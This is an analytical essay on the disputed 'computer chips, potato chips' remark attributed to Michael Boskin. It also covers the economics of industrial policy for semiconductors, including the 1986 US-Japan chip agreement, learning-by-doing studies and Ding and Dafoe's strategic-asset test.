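# "Computer chips, potato chips": are some technologies strategically special?

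## The remark and the evidence that Boskin made it

Many writers attribute the remark "Potato chips, computer chips, what's the difference?" to Michael Boskin, the Stanford economist who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers under President George H.W. Bush from 1989 to 1993. They usually quote him as adding, "A hundred dollars of one or a hundred dollars of the other is still ..." People who want governments to support advanced industries like to repeat the line, mostly as an example of what they think is wrong with economists.

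The joke contains a serious claim, that goods of equal market value are worth the same to a nation whichever industry makes them. This report calls it the equal-value claim. If it is true, a government has no economic reason to care whether the nation's factories make computer chips or potato chips, and little reason to have an industrial policy.

Industrial policy means government action meant to favour particular industries or technologies. A subsidy for chip factories counts, but a research tax credit that any firm can claim does not. The term has long been close to an insult in Washington, and some definitions largely assume that the policy is bad. Robert Atkinson quotes one from the Peterson Institute in *Computer Chips vs. Potato Chips* (2022): "government intervention against market forces to promote a favored firm or industry". He wrote the paper for a rival think tank, the Information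 Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), which favours industrial policy.

The Council consists of three economists and a small staff, who advise the president and write an annual report on the economy. It runs no programmes and awards no grants. Its chairman's opinion of the chip industry therefore matters only as far as it persuades other people in the government, and Boskin had a lot of persuading to do.

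### Why chips were a sore subject

The dispute behind the joke was largely about dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), the chips that store data while a computer is running. American firms' share of the world DRAM market fell from 70 percent in 1978 to 20 percent in 1986, while Japanese firms' share rose from under 30 percent to a peak of 75 percent. These figures come from *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin 1996), a history by an economist who had worked on the Council's staff in 1986 and 1987.

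The DRAM market was unusually easy to lose. DRAMs are standardised, so buyers hardly care who made them. A new generation arrived about every three years (16K chips in 1976, 64K in 1979 and 256K in 1982), so producers had little time to earn back what they had spent on research and equipment. Once a factory is running, an extra chip costs very little to make, so when demand falls, every producer is tempted to undercut the others. The firms that survive are the ones that can afford to lose money for a while.

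In *The Quiet Renewal of the Japan Chip Pact*, an account of the trade talks, the journalist Steven Dryden (1992) writes that Japan's chipmakers could absorb losses because they belonged to huge diversified companies, while most American chipmakers were smaller and more exposed. The Japanese government had also restricted American firms with quotas, tariffs and limits on investment until 1975. After that, it discouraged Japanese companies from buying American chips and invested more in manufacturing technology at home. For a time, Japanese chips were also better. In the slump of the mid-1980s, most American companies gave up making DRAMs.

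The chipmakers formed a lobby, the Semiconductor Industry Association, in 1977. Robert Noyce of Intel, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, reportedly spent a fifth of his time in Washington in the early 1980s. The chipmakers wanted better tax treatment for research, looser antitrust rules for joint projects, protection for their chip designs, an end to Japanese sales below cost and a guaranteed share of the Japanese market.

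The semiconductor industry's size alone would not have won it much support. Irwin puts its 1989 shipments at $25.7 billion, against $63 billion for steel, and its workforce at about 1.3 percent of manufacturing employment. Its advocates argued that because computers and weapons depended on chips, the industry was more important than its sales, which the potato chip line directly contradicts.

In a 1986 agreement with Japan, Ronald Reagan's administration gave the chipmakers much of what they asked for. Bush's administration was harder to persuade. According to Time's late-1991 article *Now This Idea Is -- Shh! -- O.K*, Bush had mocked industrial policy in the 1988 campaign as a wasteful Democratic idea, and in the first two years of his presidency White House aides rejected several proposals to put federal money into emerging technologies. Several senior officials who tried to steer help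 to strategic industries lost their jobs.

People in Silicon Valley had a grievance against the administration, so a remark like Boskin's would have spread quickly there whether or not anyone had said it.

### The versions and where they lead

The earliest known printed attribution is in *2 Kinds of Chips, 1 Kind of Challenge*, a Los Angeles Times column by Michael Schrage, a research associate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It was published on 21 January 1993, the day after Bush left office. Atkinson's paper followed 29 years later. Edoardo Campanella, a fellow at Harvard, opened an essay on the history of semiconductors with the remark (Campanella 2023), and the Taipei Times reprinted the essay. American Compass, a think tank critical of free-market economics, includes the remark on an undated web page.

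| Version | Published | When Boskin supposedly spoke | Wording | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schrage, Los Angeles Times | January 1993 | No date or occasion | Paraphrase: "no economic difference" between the two | "reportedly said" |
| Atkinson, ITIF | January 2022 | 1992, in reply to a question about semiconductor policy | First sentence only | "was supposed to have quipped" |
| Campanella | January 2023 | "Early 1990s" | Both sentences, from an unnamed "top economic adviser" | "supposedly asked" |
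| American Compass | Undated | No date | Both sentences | None: "memorably quipped" |

Wikipedia has carried a further version, which puts the remark in 1990.

Schrage's column is by far the most valuable of these because of its date. Schrage wrote as if readers already knew the story. According to the column, people in Silicon Valley had been furious about the remark, and so were thrilled when Bill Clinton won the election and chose Laura Tyson, a Berkeley economist who took their side on competitiveness, to succeed Boskin. The remark, or at least the rumour of it, therefore dates from before the end of 1992, so think tanks did not make the story up during the chip shortages of 2021.

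Schrage also had no great wish to make Boskin look foolish, and he spent most of the column defending potato chips. Frito-Lay was then about as big as Intel, with annual revenue of nearly $6 billion. Schrage described a factory where programmable computers monitored the fryers, and potatoes that growers had bred to be round. He thought the remark was "glib", but that contempt for the snack industry was too. That makes the attribution a little more credible than it would be from a lobbyist, but a columnist who needs an opening joke has little reason to check the attribution.

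The evidence ends with Schrage's word "reportedly." He did not say who had reported the remark, and he gave no date, meeting or witness. He paraphrased the remark instead of quoting it, and left out the sentence about the hundred dollars, which contains most of the economic argument.

The later versions add the detail that Schrage lacked but give no source for it. Atkinson's paper has endnotes for Thomas Friedman on the flat world and Francis Fukuyama on the end of history, but none for Boskin's quip, which appears in the same few paragraphs. Campanella and American Compass cite no source for the quip either.

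These versions may not be independent either. Campanella and American Compass give the hundred-dollars sentence in identical words, which suggests a common source. Atkinson and American Compass share a second anecdote, in which the head of a think tank is asked how much manufacturing America could afford to lose and answers "all of it". The ITIF version says the think tank works on foreign policy, the American Compass version says it works on international economic policy, and neither names the person. So one text probably drew on the other, or both drew on the same stock of stories, and together they should count as closer to one piece of evidence than two.

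One version dates the remark to 1990, and another presents it as an answer to a question asked in 1992. Both could be right only if Boskin said it more than once, and no version suggests that he did. Stories tend to pick up details such as exact words, a year and a prompting question as people retell them, so details that appear decades later without a source don't make the story more credible.

Somebody other than Boskin may have made the remark. Campanella's "top economic adviser" fits Boskin best, but the budget director, Richard Darman, and the chief of staff, John Sununu, held the same views on industrial policy and had more power. The joke could also be older than Boskin's time at the Council, because the fight over memory chips began under Reagan, whose economists were at least as hostile to federal help. People tend to attribute a good line to someone whose job title suits it, and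 this one suits the president's chief economist very well. This remains a guess, though, and none of the versions in the table names Darman, Sununu or a Reagan official.

No denial or confirmation from Boskin has come to light, and none of these writers mentions having asked. The Hoover Institution at Stanford, where Boskin is a senior fellow, has published an interview covering the Council years, *Michael Boskin On American Economic Policy Since Reagan*. The institution's summary of it lists savings, tax reform and Boskin's work on the price index among the subjects, but not chips. This silence is weak evidence either way, because people do not usually correct every quip attributed to them, and those who did say something may prefer not to discuss it.

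If proof exists, Boskin's testimony to Congress is an obvious place to look for it. The Congressional Record Index's *Boskin, Michael J* (1991) lists testimony to the House Ways and Means Committee on American international competitiveness, on 19 June 1991. The United States and Japan had signed a new semiconductor agreement eight days earlier, so this seems the most likely occasion for a congressman to have asked about chips. For 1990, the year Wikipedia gives for the remark, the sessions in the index include budgets, the economic outlook, statistics, energy and saving, which are less promising.

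The Hoover Institution has opened Boskin's papers from the Bush years, including speeches, memoranda and correspondence. The George H.W. Bush Presidential Library holds statements to committees, remarks at economic conferences and talking points. None of the published versions cites any of this material.

### What Boskin demonstrably thought

The remark is at least consistent with Boskin's reported views. In late 1991, Time named him, Sununu and Darman as leading the White House argument that the market was better than government at determining which technologies should go from the laboratory to the shops.

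Boskin signed the annual report of February 1990, in which the Council of Economic Advisers (1990) held that "government's role should be modest, with limited, targeted, and cost-effective policies". The report opens with five principles for economic policy: less federal borrowing, steady monetary policy, fewer barriers to innovation and investment, less regulation and freer trade. None of them singles out an industry. But the Council devoted a good part of a chapter to technological progress and growth, including a section on strengthening the country's research base.

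The renewal of the chip agreement in 1991 was a more direct test. American trade negotiators saw the Council as the agency most opposed to intervention and the Commerce Department as the most in favor, so they needed the consent of these two most. The Council objected to keeping a target of 20 percent for the foreign share of Japan's chip market. Linn Williams, the deputy trade representative, got round this by making "access" to the market the aim and market share just one way of measuring it. The Council then agreed, though the new text still recorded an expectation that the foreign share would pass 20 percent by the end of 1992. Dryden credits part of the success to Williams's college friendship with John Taylor, another of the Council's three members, and does not report what Boskin said. Still, if the Council had seen no difference between computer chips and potato chips, one might have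 expected it to hold out longer.

By then the whole administration was softening. Bush signed a law in late 1991 authorising $638 million for high-performance computing. The Advanced Technology Program, which gave research grants to private companies, grew from $10 million in 1990 to $36 million in 1991. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) attributed the change largely to Bush's science adviser, D. Allan Bromley. The White House settled on funding "precompetitive, generic technology", as Time reported, meaning broad technologies at an early stage, rather than finished products or particular companies. One official pleaded with the magazine not to call this industrial policy.

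All this supports the attribution less than it seems to. If Boskin made the remark, the record should show that he distrusted industrial policy. But if an angry chip executive made it up, that executive would also have picked an economist who distrusted industrial policy. The record fits both stories about equally well, so it is weak evidence for either one over the other.

The remark that computer chips and potato chips are equally valuable also goes further than anything in Boskin's documented record. The arguments on record are about who should choose technologies. One is that markets choose better than officials do. Another, which Dryden attributes to Sununu and Darman, is that the government was not set up to rescue the chip industry and could not do it efficiently. Someone can believe both and still think that computer chips matter far more to a country than potato chips.

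It is probably still more likely than not that Boskin said something of the sort, because the story was already familiar in Silicon Valley by the time the Bush administration ended. The exact words are much less certain, especially the sentence about a hundred dollars. A careful writer would leave off the quotation marks and keep Schrage's "reportedly". The equal-value claim can be discussed without attributing it to anyone, and plenty of economists would defend some version of it under their own names.

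## Why equal prices might mean equal value, and when they do not

Nobody who defends the equal-value claim thinks a country could swap all its computer chips for potato chips and carry on as before. The claim is about the next hundred dollars' worth. A rich country already makes or buys plenty of both, and the question is whether it gains anything by moving some workers and machines from one to the other. Economists who answer no are relying on five premises:

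1. Prices reflect what buyers gain. People keep buying until one more memory chip, or one more bag of potato chips, is worth about what it costs them.
2. Costs reflect what the resources could earn elsewhere. If a chip factory pays an engineer $100,000, some other employer would have got about $100,000 of work out of the same person.
3. Producers earn no lasting rents. A rent is whatever labour and capital earn above what they would earn in their next best use. High profits attract new firms, which compete the rents away.
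4. No benefits spill over to others. A benefit or cost that falls on people other than those who decide on an activity is an externality, and market prices leave it out.
5. The country can buy what it does not make, whenever it needs it.

Suppose some workers and machines can make either $100 of potato chips or $90 of computer chips at world prices. If they make potato chips, the country can sell them and buy $100 of computer chips. So if the premises hold, a country that wants more computer chips should make potato chips and trade them. A government that pushes the workers and machines into computer chips costs the country $10, which is worthwhile only if the switch also brings the country more than $10 of benefits that the price leaves out.

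Schrage defended the snack industry in his Los Angeles Times column by arguing that potato chips are high technology too, down to a delivery system at Frito-Lay that rivalled Federal Express. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks computer chips matter because they are sophisticated, but sophistication is not one of the premises. Potato chip makers also recover starch from the slices and sell it to paper companies, and because the paper companies pay for it, that benefit is already in the price. An industry would be special if it produced a benefit that nobody pays for, whether its product was simple or very advanced.

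Prices and wages sometimes fail to reflect real values and costs. For example, employing someone who would otherwise be unemployed costs the country less than the wage. But this is equally true in a potato chip factory, so it gives no reason to prefer computer chips. The case for computer chips has to rest on rents, spillovers or security of supply. Even if that case succeeds, it shows only that the industry is special, not that a government can improve on the market's result. These are separate questions, and the two sides have often failed to address each other's arguments because they were answering different ones.

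### Rents and the race down the learning curve

Strategic trade theory, which economists developed largely in the 1980s, is about industries where rents last because there is room for only a few firms. Suppose one firm alone in a market would earn $50 million, but two would lose $10 million each. If one government promises its firm $15 million to enter, the firm will enter whatever its rival does. The rival sees this and stays out. The subsidised country collects $50 million of rent, mostly from foreign customers if it exports most of the output. The subsidy itself stays within the country, as a transfer from taxpayers to the firm.

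But the other government can do the same. If it does, both firms enter and both countries lose $10 million. Van de Gevel (1996), in *From Strategic Trade Policy to Strategic Alliances in the Global Semiconductor Industry*, compares this to a prisoners' dilemma, a game in which each side's sensible choice leaves both worse off.

Chips looked like a good candidate for the theory because of learning by doing, the fall in a producer's costs as its total past output grows. Making a chip requires extremely precise control of temperature, timing and dust, and factories get the details right largely by trial and error. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90 percent of output can be defective when production of a chip begins, and that this can fall below 10 percent with experience. The firm that has made the most chips therefore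 tends to have the lowest costs and can undercut its rivals. A government that reserves its home market for its own firms gives them the production experience they need to win sales abroad.

Baldwin and Krugman (1986), in *Market Access and International Competition*, tested this on the 16K memory chip, the first that Japan exported on a large scale. In their model, each firm chooses a capacity at the start and keeps it for the life of the product. The number of working chips per batch is proportional to the number of batches the firm has made so far, raised to the power 0.39. A firm with twice the capacity therefore makes about 2.6 times as many working chips, and each chip costs about 24 percent less.

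They then fitted the model to the market of 1978 to 1983, which they simplified to six identical American firms and three identical Japanese ones. American firms sold well at home and in Europe but had a small share in Japan, although shipping added only about 5 percent to costs. Baldwin and Krugman attributed the gap to hidden protection and calculated that it worked like a 26 percent tariff. When they removed this tariff from the model, the Japanese firms never entered the industry, even in Japan.

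So protection may well have created Japan's memory industry, but Baldwin and Krugman also found that it cost Japan more than it gained. In the model, firms keep entering until nobody earns much above cost. Japan's firms therefore earned hardly any rent from the market they won, and Japanese buyers bore the cost of protecting them.

That assumption makes the simulation a poor test of whether rents existed. Baldwin and Krugman also had to assume that firms competed much less fiercely than economists usually suppose, because with ordinary rivalry the learning effects would have left room for only about two firms. They asked readers to treat the results very cautiously. Still, the industry's finances in those years don't suggest large rents. Almost all the major chipmakers lost money in 1985 (Hart 1987, *The Origins of the U.S.-Japanese Semiconductor Dispute*). Rents may be much larger in other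 kinds of chip than they were in memory in the 1980s.

### Whether the lessons stay at home

Baldwin and Krugman chose not to address what they called "the $64K question", whether making memory chips brings external benefits to the country that makes them. Laura Tyson thought it did. Usually called a cautious activist, she favored leaving most industries to the market but intervening where spillovers were large and foreign governments were already doing so. In a 1986 paper that Irwin and Klenow quote, Tyson and two colleagues argued that chipmaking generates "critically important spillovers" and that Japan's policies and industrial structure kept those spillovers inside Japan.

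If that was right, free trade was a bad deal for the United States. Japanese firms could learn from American firms because American engineers changed jobs often and the American industry was open to foreign investors, but American firms learned nothing in return.

Irwin and Klenow set out to check. They had quarterly shipments for 32 firms and seven generations of memory chip, from 1974 to 1992. They had no data on costs, so they inferred each firm's costs from the market price, the firm's market share and an estimate of how strongly demand responds to price. Then they asked what kind of past output best explained the fall in costs, using this measure of a firm's experience:

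experience = own past output + a × past output of other firms in the same country + b × past output of firms abroad

If firms learned only from themselves, *a* and *b* would both be zero. If Tyson was right about national spillovers, *a* would be clearly larger than *b*.

Costs fell by about 20 percent with each doubling of experience. The average value of *a* was 0.28 and of *b* 0.32, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a chip made by another firm. It learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones. Japanese firms learned no faster than others. The data did not support the idea that learning flowed only one way, although the estimates of how much Japanese firms learned from one another were too imprecise to support firm conclusions.

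This can determine whether the country recovers the $10 in the example. Suppose that making $90 of computer chips also gives other chipmakers knowledge worth $15. If all those chipmakers are at home, the country comes out $5 ahead. If the knowledge spreads evenly around the world and the country has a third of the industry, it keeps only $5 of the $15 and still loses $5 from the switch. The other $10 goes to foreign chipmakers, so a subsidy for the switch would mostly benefit them.

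The lessons also went out of date quickly. Experience with one generation of chips clearly helped with the next in only two of seven cases. This is evidence against the fear that a country that lost one generation of memory chips would lose all the later ones, which is what people meant when they called these chips "technology drivers".

*Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026), a revision of a 2024 paper, is a more recent study that covers the rest of the industry. It uses 17,089 survey responses from 2004 to 2019, given by firms that design chips and pay foundries (contract factories) to make them. The survey gives prices, quantities and technical features for processors and other chips. The study excludes memory chips.

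| What the model lets a producer learn from | Cost reduction per doubling of experience |
|---|---|
| Its own output of the same technology | 4.5% |
| Also its own output of other technologies | 12.4% |
| Also foreign output of the same technology | 22.3% |

In the full model a producer learns about seven times as much from its own output as from the same amount of foreign output. But foreign output is so much larger that it probably contributes more in total. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that customers and equipment suppliers carry knowledge from one foundry to the next.

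The evidence for learning across borders is that latecomers such as China start out charging less than the leaders, Taiwan and Japan, did when they started. The paper adjusts for wages and quality and attributes much of the remaining difference to learning from the leaders, but it could not rule out government subsidies in the early years of production. The survey identifies each foundry only by country, so the model treats each country as one producer and cannot show whether knowledge spreads more easily within a country than between countries. Irwin and Klenow's paper is still the better evidence on that point, even though it is about memory chips from decades ago.

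Learning that stays inside a firm gives the government no reason to step in, because the firm already has a full incentive to pursue it. Firms seem to act on that incentive. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwan's producers would typically have charged about 9 percent more if they had ignored the value of practice.

These findings do not fully refute Tyson's argument. Both studies measure what chipmakers learn from making chips, but not what computer makers, software firms or universities gain from having chipmakers nearby, which advocates of the industry cared about at least as much. Those benefits could be large, and nobody has measured them nearly as well. Knowledge might also stop crossing borders, since it crosses because firms license technology, share research and hire foreign engineers, and firms or governments can stop all of these.

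### When a country cannot buy

Atkinson argues in the ITIF paper that computer chips differ from potato chips because we "can survive without the latter, but not the former." That argument is not enough on its own. People cannot survive without food or water either, and both are cheap in rich countries because they are plentiful. We can know that losing all of something would be a disaster and still know little about the value of making slightly more of it.

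Atkinson also claims, as his argument requires, that supply could disappear all at once. If China came to dominate semiconductors, it could withhold them to get its way, or cripple American weapons production in a war. He reserves the term "strategic" for industries in which lost production would be slow and technically difficult to restore. Potato chips would not qualify, because a country cut off from them could start making its own within weeks.

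Learning by doing makes this worse because it gives an advantage to whoever is already ahead, so production tends to concentrate in a few places. Foundries in Taiwan made 56 percent of the wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips) in Goldberg and colleagues' survey, and American foundries made 7 percent. Bown and Wang (2024) see this concentration in East Asia as a concern beyond the usual arguments about market leadership.

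During the chip shortage of 2021, carmakers had to stop production lines because they lacked chips that cost a tiny fraction of the price of a car. The price of a chip did not reflect what it was worth to a carmaker that had run out.

But the shortage is weaker evidence for industrial policy than it seems. A carmaker that can't finish its cars for lack of chips bears most of the loss itself, so it has good reason to hold spare chips or sign longer contracts. Domestic factories are also vulnerable to disruption. Lincicome (2021), of the free-market Cato Institute, pointed out to Congress that a freeze in Texas that year stopped production at several American chip factories, which made the shortage worse. Having suppliers in several places protects a country better than having them all at home.

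War is different because its losses fall on people who had no part in a firm's decision about where to buy. *Power and Resilience* (Kooi, 2024) gives the clearest account of why markets would provide too little resilience to such losses. Countries bargain knowing that conflict is possible. A country that would suffer less from a break in trade can refuse more demands, so its resilience is valuable even if war never happens. But resilience depends largely on where private firms build factories, and no firm gets paid for improving its government's bargaining position.

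Kooi then asked which American industries would be most worth expanding before a conflict over Taiwan. Semiconductors ranked first in the scenario where trade between the United States and Taiwan collapses. Other industries use them as inputs and cannot easily replace them, buyers cannot easily switch to suppliers in other countries, and a large share of American semiconductor imports comes from Taiwan. Kooi also estimated that the value of bringing production home in the most exposed industries rose more than fivefold between 1997 and 2017.

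Exports can also harm security. *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Alekseev and Lin, 2025) gives the example of an American chip sold to China. Of each dollar of sales, roughly 20 cents' worth ends up with the Chinese military, while 10 cents' worth returns to American buyers inside electronics. The seller has no reason to take the military's share into account. Exporting potato chips poses little such risk because they contribute almost nothing to weapons.

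These models assume the externality they describe. Its value depends on how likely a war is and how bad losing it would be, which market data can't settle. Alekseev and Lin infer from American military budgets that the government values winning a conflict with China at 2.5 times annual national output, but they warn that this figure is sensitive to their assumptions about existing weapons stocks. Even so, the equal-value claim looks weakest on security. Losing $10 on every $100 may be a reasonable insurance premium for a product that an enemy could cut off, but it would make no sense for snacks.

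Some committed free traders have accepted this in principle. Adam Smith supported laws that favoured British shipping because the navy needed sailors, and Milton and Rose Friedman conceded that defence might occasionally justify keeping an uneconomic factory open.

### Can the government do better? The 1986 agreement

The usual free-market reply is that even if chips are special, governments will choose badly. Lincicome argues that officials don't know which products have a future, face few checks on political influence and rarely stop failing projects. The 1986 agreement with Japan is a reasonable test of this argument, because the chip industry had about as good a claim to be special as any.

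American chipmakers may well have been right that Japanese firms were selling below cost, but such sales were not necessarily a plot. Even without a slump, Hart explains, any chipmaker has a reason to sell below its current cost, because the experience of making more chips lowers its later costs through learning by doing. Under the agreement, the two governments set minimum prices for memory chips, the Japanese government pressed its firms to cut output, and Japan promised to buy more foreign chips.

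Reason's *When the Chips Are Down* reports that prices more than doubled in little over a year, and cites an estimate by Kenneth Flamm of the Brookings Institution that this added over $100 to the price of a $600 computer. Reason is a libertarian magazine and opposed the agreement. Some of the rise would probably have happened without the agreement. Baldwin and Krugman noted at the time that memory prices had fallen by a factor of ten and then tripled in the eighteen months before the summer of 1986. Irwin and Klenow tried to isolate the agreement's effect and found that it was like raising Japanese producers' costs by about 25 percent for 64K and 256K chips, and by much less for the newer 1M chip.

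Even on this more modest estimate, the agreement hurt the wrong people by raising the price of parts for computer makers, who were the largest American customers for chips and the industry for which chips were supposed to be strategic. Japanese firms collected the higher price on every chip they still sold, so a policy meant to restrain them may have given them rents they had not been getting from the market.

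Van de Gevel credits the agreement and Sematech, a research consortium partly funded by the government, with reviving American chipmakers. But by his own figures, their share of the world semiconductor market rose only from 39 percent in 1991 to 39.8 percent in 1995. Japan's share fell from 46 to 39.5 percent over the same years, while South Korean and Taiwanese producers grew. American firms might have done worse without the agreement, but there is no way to test this.

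Governments do not always fail at this. Taiwan's government set up the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) in 1987, and it became the world's leading foundry. Goldberg and colleagues conclude that government support was critical to the industry's early growth in several countries, although they found that only the United States built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology. Critics tend to cite the failures, while advocates cite Taiwan. A thriving industry does not prove that the policy made the country better off, since in Baldwin and Krugman's simulation Japan gained a chip industry and was still worse off.

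The failure of the 1986 agreement is a stronger argument against price floors than against government support in general. The agreement used trade policy, making foreign chips more expensive. Kooi argues that a government that wants factories should subsidise them, because protection also hurts everyone who buys the product. Alekseev and Lin estimate that in a contest between the United States and China, industrial policy has about five times as much effect as trade policy.

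For such cases, the Friedmans sensibly proposed that governments compare the cost of different ways to reach the same security goal, and use a tariff only if it is the cheapest. Lincicome quotes this test with approval. For chips, the alternatives would include stockpiles, subsidised factories at home and bigger peacetime orders from South Korea, so that its factories already have the capacity if Taiwan's are lost. The Friedmans added that governments seldom make the comparison.

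## Ding and Dafoe's test for a strategic asset

A government can't make the Friedmans' comparison of stockpiles and tariffs for every product, so it first has to decide which goods to consider. Ding and Dafoe (2021) proposed a test for this in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*. Jeffrey Ding was then a doctoral student at Oxford, where Allan Dafoe directed a centre on the governance of AI. They define a strategic asset as a good or technology with an important rivalrous externality that firms or military organisations will not handle well on their own. An externality is rivalrous if it helps or harms one nation relative to its rivals.

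The article is not a reply to Boskin and never mentions him or potato chips. Neither does *Artificial Challenged Intelligence*, the issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter that announced the article, nor the abstract of the first draft, *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (2020). That abstract lists a case study of the Avon 2, a 1950s jet engine, which is missing from the published article. ITIF's *Marshaling National Power Industries to Preserve US Strength and Thwart China* (2024) does connect the potato chip remark to strategic industries, presenting it as the attitude that a policy for them has to overcome.

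But the article bears directly on the claim that computer chips and potato chips are of equal value. Ding and Dafoe explain what would have to be true of computer chips, but not of potato chips, for a government to have a strategic reason to care which one its country makes.

### What earlier definitions missed

Ding and Dafoe sort earlier writers into three camps. One camp holds that a good is strategic if it is useful in war. American export controls largely follow this view, as did the Pentagon's annual lists of critical technologies from 1989 to 1992. This definition is too broad, because armies need many things that any country can easily make or buy, and senior leaders don't have to worry about those.

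Others define strategic goods by their lack of substitutes. Theodore Osgood wrote in 1957 that a good is strategic if buyers barely cut back when its price rises and no replacement is available. This is close to Atkinson's argument about what a country can survive without. Osgood's definition works well for oil, but it misses technologies that matter because of what they do for other industries. It also tends to leave out rivalry. If a natural disaster cut off the oil of both sides in a war, both would suffer, but neither would gain an advantage.

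Strategic trade theorists consider benefits to other industries, but they mostly ignore the armed forces and rarely distinguish industries that are hard to enter from those that help everyone else.

Ding and Dafoe combine ideas from each camp and express them in terms of externalities. Their most useful step is to treat the branches of the armed forces like firms. A navy weighs its own costs and benefits and has little reason to consider what its choices do for the air force. The same analysis therefore works for a weapon that is never sold on a market.

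### Why the factors multiply

The test comes as a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × nationalization

Importance is the asset's usefulness to the economy or the military, so freight transport scores higher than high-end fashion. Externality is the extent to which firms and military organisations will neglect the asset. Nationalization is the degree to which the externality affects one nation and not its rivals, and does not refer to state ownership.

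Suppose a medical discovery scores 0.9 for importance and 0.8 for externality, but only 0.1 for nationalization, because foreign hospitals will soon be using it too. A new machine tool scores 0.6 on all three. (These scores are invented.) Adding the scores would give both a total of 1.8, but multiplying them gives the discovery 0.072 and the machine tool 0.216, three times as much.

Multiplying makes sense because a strategic asset needs all three properties at once. However important an asset is, it gives a country no advantage over rivals that share its benefits equally.

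It also means that the formula is narrower than the equal-value claim, which is about what a country gains, whether or not its rivals gain too. The medical discovery could do far more for a country's citizens than the machine tool, and the market might badly underfund it. Ding and Dafoe accept this, and say that such assets may still deserve government attention. A low score means only that the asset does little for a country's position against its rivals, not that the market price is right.

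### Three ways to pass

The article describes three forms of the externality, which correspond roughly to three premises of the equal-value claim: that rents don't last, that benefits don't spill over, and that a country can always buy what it doesn't make.

Under the cumulative logic, an asset is strategic because early or large producers gain advantages that keep others out. The article's main example is aircraft engines since 1945. China's defence firms still trailed the leading producers despite government support, because research was expensive and much had to be learned from practice. Stealth fighters illustrate this logic even more clearly, because the knowledge of how to build them is spread across large organisations. A rival could steal the blueprints, or even kidnap engineers, and still be unable to make one.

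This logic fits the definition of a strategic asset rather poorly. A barrier to entry is not in itself an externality, and a firm that expects to profit behind one already has a reason to invest. Ding and Dafoe reply that high barriers lead markets to invest too little, which is plausible for an engine that takes many years and a large, risky investment to develop. But underinvestment has to be shown for each industry, and steep learning curves alone are not enough evidence of it.

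The infrastructure logic covers assets that benefit much of the national economy or military, but whose makers capture only part of the gain. Railways benefited the American economy in this way in the nineteenth century by letting workers move, factories grow and fresh food travel.

The military example is radar, in which Germany had an early lead over Britain. The German navy began work on radar in the early 1930s but told the air force nothing. When British bombers raided Germany two days after Britain declared war, German radar detected them, but no fighters took off to meet them because Germany had no system linking radar units to fighter units. British radar was less advanced, but it was part of a single air-defence system that tracked the number and course of enemy aircraft. The German air force lost the benefit of the navy's work, and only someone with authority over both branches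 could have fixed the problem.

Under the dependency logic, an asset is strategic because it is essential, has few substitutes and can be cut off. Chile produced almost 80 percent of the world's nitrates, which Germany used to make explosives. In the First World War, the British navy stopped the shipments to Germany. An explosives maker buying Chilean nitrates in peacetime would have considered the price and perhaps its own risk of running out, but not the risk of Germany losing a war. Germany might have been defeated much sooner if it had not developed synthetic nitrogen.

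Nitrates also show that an asset can stop being strategic. The article gives dates for each of its examples, such as 1914 to 1918 for nitrates. Steel was no longer strategic by the 1990s, because the technology for making it had become standard and spread easily.

An asset can be strategic in more than one way, and the ways can conflict. Before the First World War, Winston Churchill had to decide whether the Royal Navy should switch from coal to oil. Oil would make its ships faster and extend their range, which would help the whole military, so the infrastructure logic favoured switching. But Britain had plenty of coal and would have to import oil from distant countries, so the dependency logic favoured staying with coal. The formula gives no way to settle such a conflict.

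### From potato chips to integrated circuits

Ding and Dafoe score some of their examples with zeros and ones, which they call a simplification. They don't score potato chips, but one of their scored examples, a new brewing technology, is a close match. Even if brewers learned so much from practice that nobody could catch up, beer affects national power too little for this to matter.

| Asset | Importance | Externality | Nationalization | Strategic? |
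|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potato chips | Low | Low | Low | No |
| M240 machine gun | High | Low | Low | No |
| Published basic science | High | High | Low | No |
| Integrated circuits | High | High | High | Yes |

The M240 is standard equipment for American infantry platoons and armoured vehicles. It fails the test because most countries can easily build or buy something like it. This result most clearly separates the test from the military camp's definition, and it seems right. A general would miss machine guns long before missing a slightly better radar network, but the army can get machine guns without the president's help.

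Basic science fails for a different reason. Its benefits are large and the people who produce it capture only a small part of them, but anyone in the world can read the journals, so the benefits aren't confined to one country.

Ding and Dafoe argue that integrated circuits, the chips in computers, pass under all three logics. Only a few firms have the money and experience to keep up with constant technical change. Better chips improve computers, machine tools and robots. A small group of foundries makes the chips that military aircraft, radar and electronic warfare systems need. They say oil, their prototype of a strategic asset, also passes under all three. Russell and McGravey (2025) argue that oil is a good analogy for chips, and a better one than nuclear technology, partly because private firms dominate both industries and both have vulnerable supply chains.

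The evidence for the three logics is uneven, though. Ding and Dafoe mention doubts about whether firms invest too little in chips, and cite a 1988 study which found that chipmakers could capture most of the benefits of their research. They cite 1986 work by Tyson and two colleagues for the claim that spillovers tend to stay in one region. But Irwin and Klenow's results would mean a low nationalization score, at least for what memory chipmakers learn from one another, and Baldwin and Krugman's simulation casts some doubt on the rents.

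These objections don't affect the dependency logic, which requires neither rents nor local spillovers. It requires only that suppliers be few and located where an enemy could reach them. So the case for chips rests mostly on dependency, which is also how the article's own tables classify them.

"Integrated circuits" is also a broad category. It includes both the cheap chip in a washing machine and the most advanced processor, and a country could depend dangerously on foreign suppliers for one but not the other. Ding and Dafoe admit they have not settled whether the test should apply to single inventions, families of techniques or whole industries.

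### The lists of critical technologies

The article's historical evidence comes from the years when American officials worried about Japan. Government agencies, academics and industry associations published dozens of major lists of technologies that the United States supposedly had to keep. The main federal effort was the National Critical Technologies Panel, set up in 1990. It gave no criteria for what made a technology critical, and left the choice to thirteen people from government and industry. Mary Ellen Mogee reviewed six such reports and found that most involved little or no original research or guiding theory.

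Lists made this way tend to include whatever sounds advanced. Ding and Dafoe use "false positive" for an asset that officials treated as strategic but that fails the test, and "false negative" for one that passes but that officials overlooked.

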